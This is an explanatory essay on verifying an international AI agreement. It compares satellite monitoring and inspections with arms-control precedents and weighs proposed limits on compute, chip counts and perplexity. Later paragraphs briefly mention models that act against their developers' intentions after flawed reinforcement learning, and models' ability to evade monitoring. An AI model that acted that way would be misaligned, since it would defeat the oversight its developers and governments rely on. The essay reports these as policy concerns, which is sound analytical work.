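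Declaring a very large commercial data center gives an attacker little new information, because satellites can find it anyway. Declaring small clusters and military computers reveals much more, and their owners have the most reason to hide them. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access, which would protect what is inside but not conceal the location. Leaving out Article XII, which authorizes attacks on declared sites, would make it easier for governments to describe the declarations as reassurance, though it would not make any building safer from attack.

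### Too much or too little

A theory by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that monitoring can expose a country's weaknesses, explains why this problem is so common. A deal is possible only if the observed country can safely show enough for the observer to trust it. When it can't, the two sides may fail to reach an agreement even though both would be better off with one.

The best argument for an agreement without inspections is that each side reveals little more than the other could see anyway. An inspector in a data center might learn how a company arranges its chips or trains its models, and a model is a file that a spy can copy. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

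Negotiators could also agree on it faster. SALT I took two and a half years, while If Anyone Builds It puts the intermittent negotiations for START, which had inspectors, at nine years. SALT I was quicker partly because it limited less, but a nine-year negotiation about AI would probably produce rules for technology that no longer mattered.

Governments already watch each other's data centers, so they could start without first creating a new institution. Remote monitoring can also continue during a political dispute. Russia shut out American inspectors under New START, but it could not stop American satellites from photographing its silos. Even MIRI's plan begins without foreign inspectors. In its first two stages, the United States and China would track chips at home, exchange confidential information about the locations and capacities of data centers, and notify each other before large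 training runs. A promise of non-interference would fit well in those stages, since the 1972 promise and its strategic successors never bound China.

The argument against relying on outside monitoring is that it reveals too little. Scher and colleagues expect that if each country can rely only on voluntary declarations, "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips," and the U.S. will assume the same of China. They argue that with current technology nobody can verify what chips are doing without physical access to them.

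Violations could also happen much faster under an AI agreement. The Soviets needed months to dig a silo, but a lawful data center with 10,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40 percent of peak speed. Satellites would have seen the site being built long before, but they would not see its owner switch from serving customers to a forbidden training run.

How much this matters depends on what a single violation could do. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the strategic balance, so the superpowers could tolerate some uncertainty. MIRI thinks that one project anywhere could lead to human extinction. On that view, *a* is extremely high, and inspectors, chip controls and research restrictions are all justified together. Someone who expects AI to advance more gradually, with several warnings, could accept a much lower *a*. People who disagree about whether AI needs inspectors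 often disagree much more about this danger than about what satellites can see.

Negotiators can also lower *a* by choosing a cruder limit, or raise *b* by choosing inspection methods that reveal less, as New START did with shrouds over the reentry vehicles. The draft's automated checks at sensitive sites would have a similar effect, if engineers can make them secure. In an agreement without inspectors, negotiators can change only the limit.

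### Limits that outsiders could check

| What the agreement limits | What outside monitoring can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number or size of very large sites | Construction, cooling and power supply | Better chips in the same building, smaller hidden sites |
| Total AI chips in a country | A rough total from production and sales records | Smuggled chips, some chips made at home, present locations |
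| Size of training runs | Whether a known site is large enough | Whether the chips trained anything, and for how long |
| Capability of models | How well released products perform | Unreleased models and abilities the developer has hidden |

A limit on very large sites is the closest match to the Interim Agreement's limit on silos, but the parties would have to keep lowering it as chips improved.

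Counting a country's chips is harder. The evidence comes mostly from companies' records, which a promise not to interfere with sensors does not protect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place and running at peak speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP therefore could not survive an error of a few percent in the count, though a limit on total chips could.

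Outside monitoring can rule out a training run only where no site is large enough for it. Even then, the size of a run is an incomplete guide to the model's capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, would miss gains from letting models reason longer before they answer. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show pretraining progress accelerating over the past year or so. The warning about other sources of progress was still right, and it also applies to the draft's main threshold.

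### Limits on capability

A limit on capability would address the danger directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty.

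OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. One that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which is better. The average inside the brackets is the pretraining loss. Researchers can use either the perplexity or the loss.

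One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP limit is that it usually reflects the improvement when a company finds a way to train a better model with the same amount of computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to computation alone for this reason.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, its chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

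The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives feedback on its results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though o3 was more capable, which is strong evidence against using loss alone.

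Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly whenever a Z appears. They still think the proposal would do some good, and consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

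Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

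So far this has concerned companies that report their own numbers. Rival governments would face a further problem, because perplexity cannot be observed from outside. To check it, a foreign tester would need the model as it was after pretraining, a text that the developer had not used in training, and some assurance that the company had no better model elsewhere. A foreign government can buy access to a released product and test it, but the results would not reveal the original loss or what the company has kept back. Relying on reported perplexity would be like relying on each side's own figures for missile throw-weight under SALT II, with no radar or telemetry to check them.

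The secrecy problem is milder. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own figures within days. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the companies seem able to publish the figures safely, but the figures alone are not enough to earn a suspicious rival's trust.

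Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent. But they would require more access than measuring perplexity does, because testers would have to work with the company's strongest unreleased models and learn how its researchers use them.
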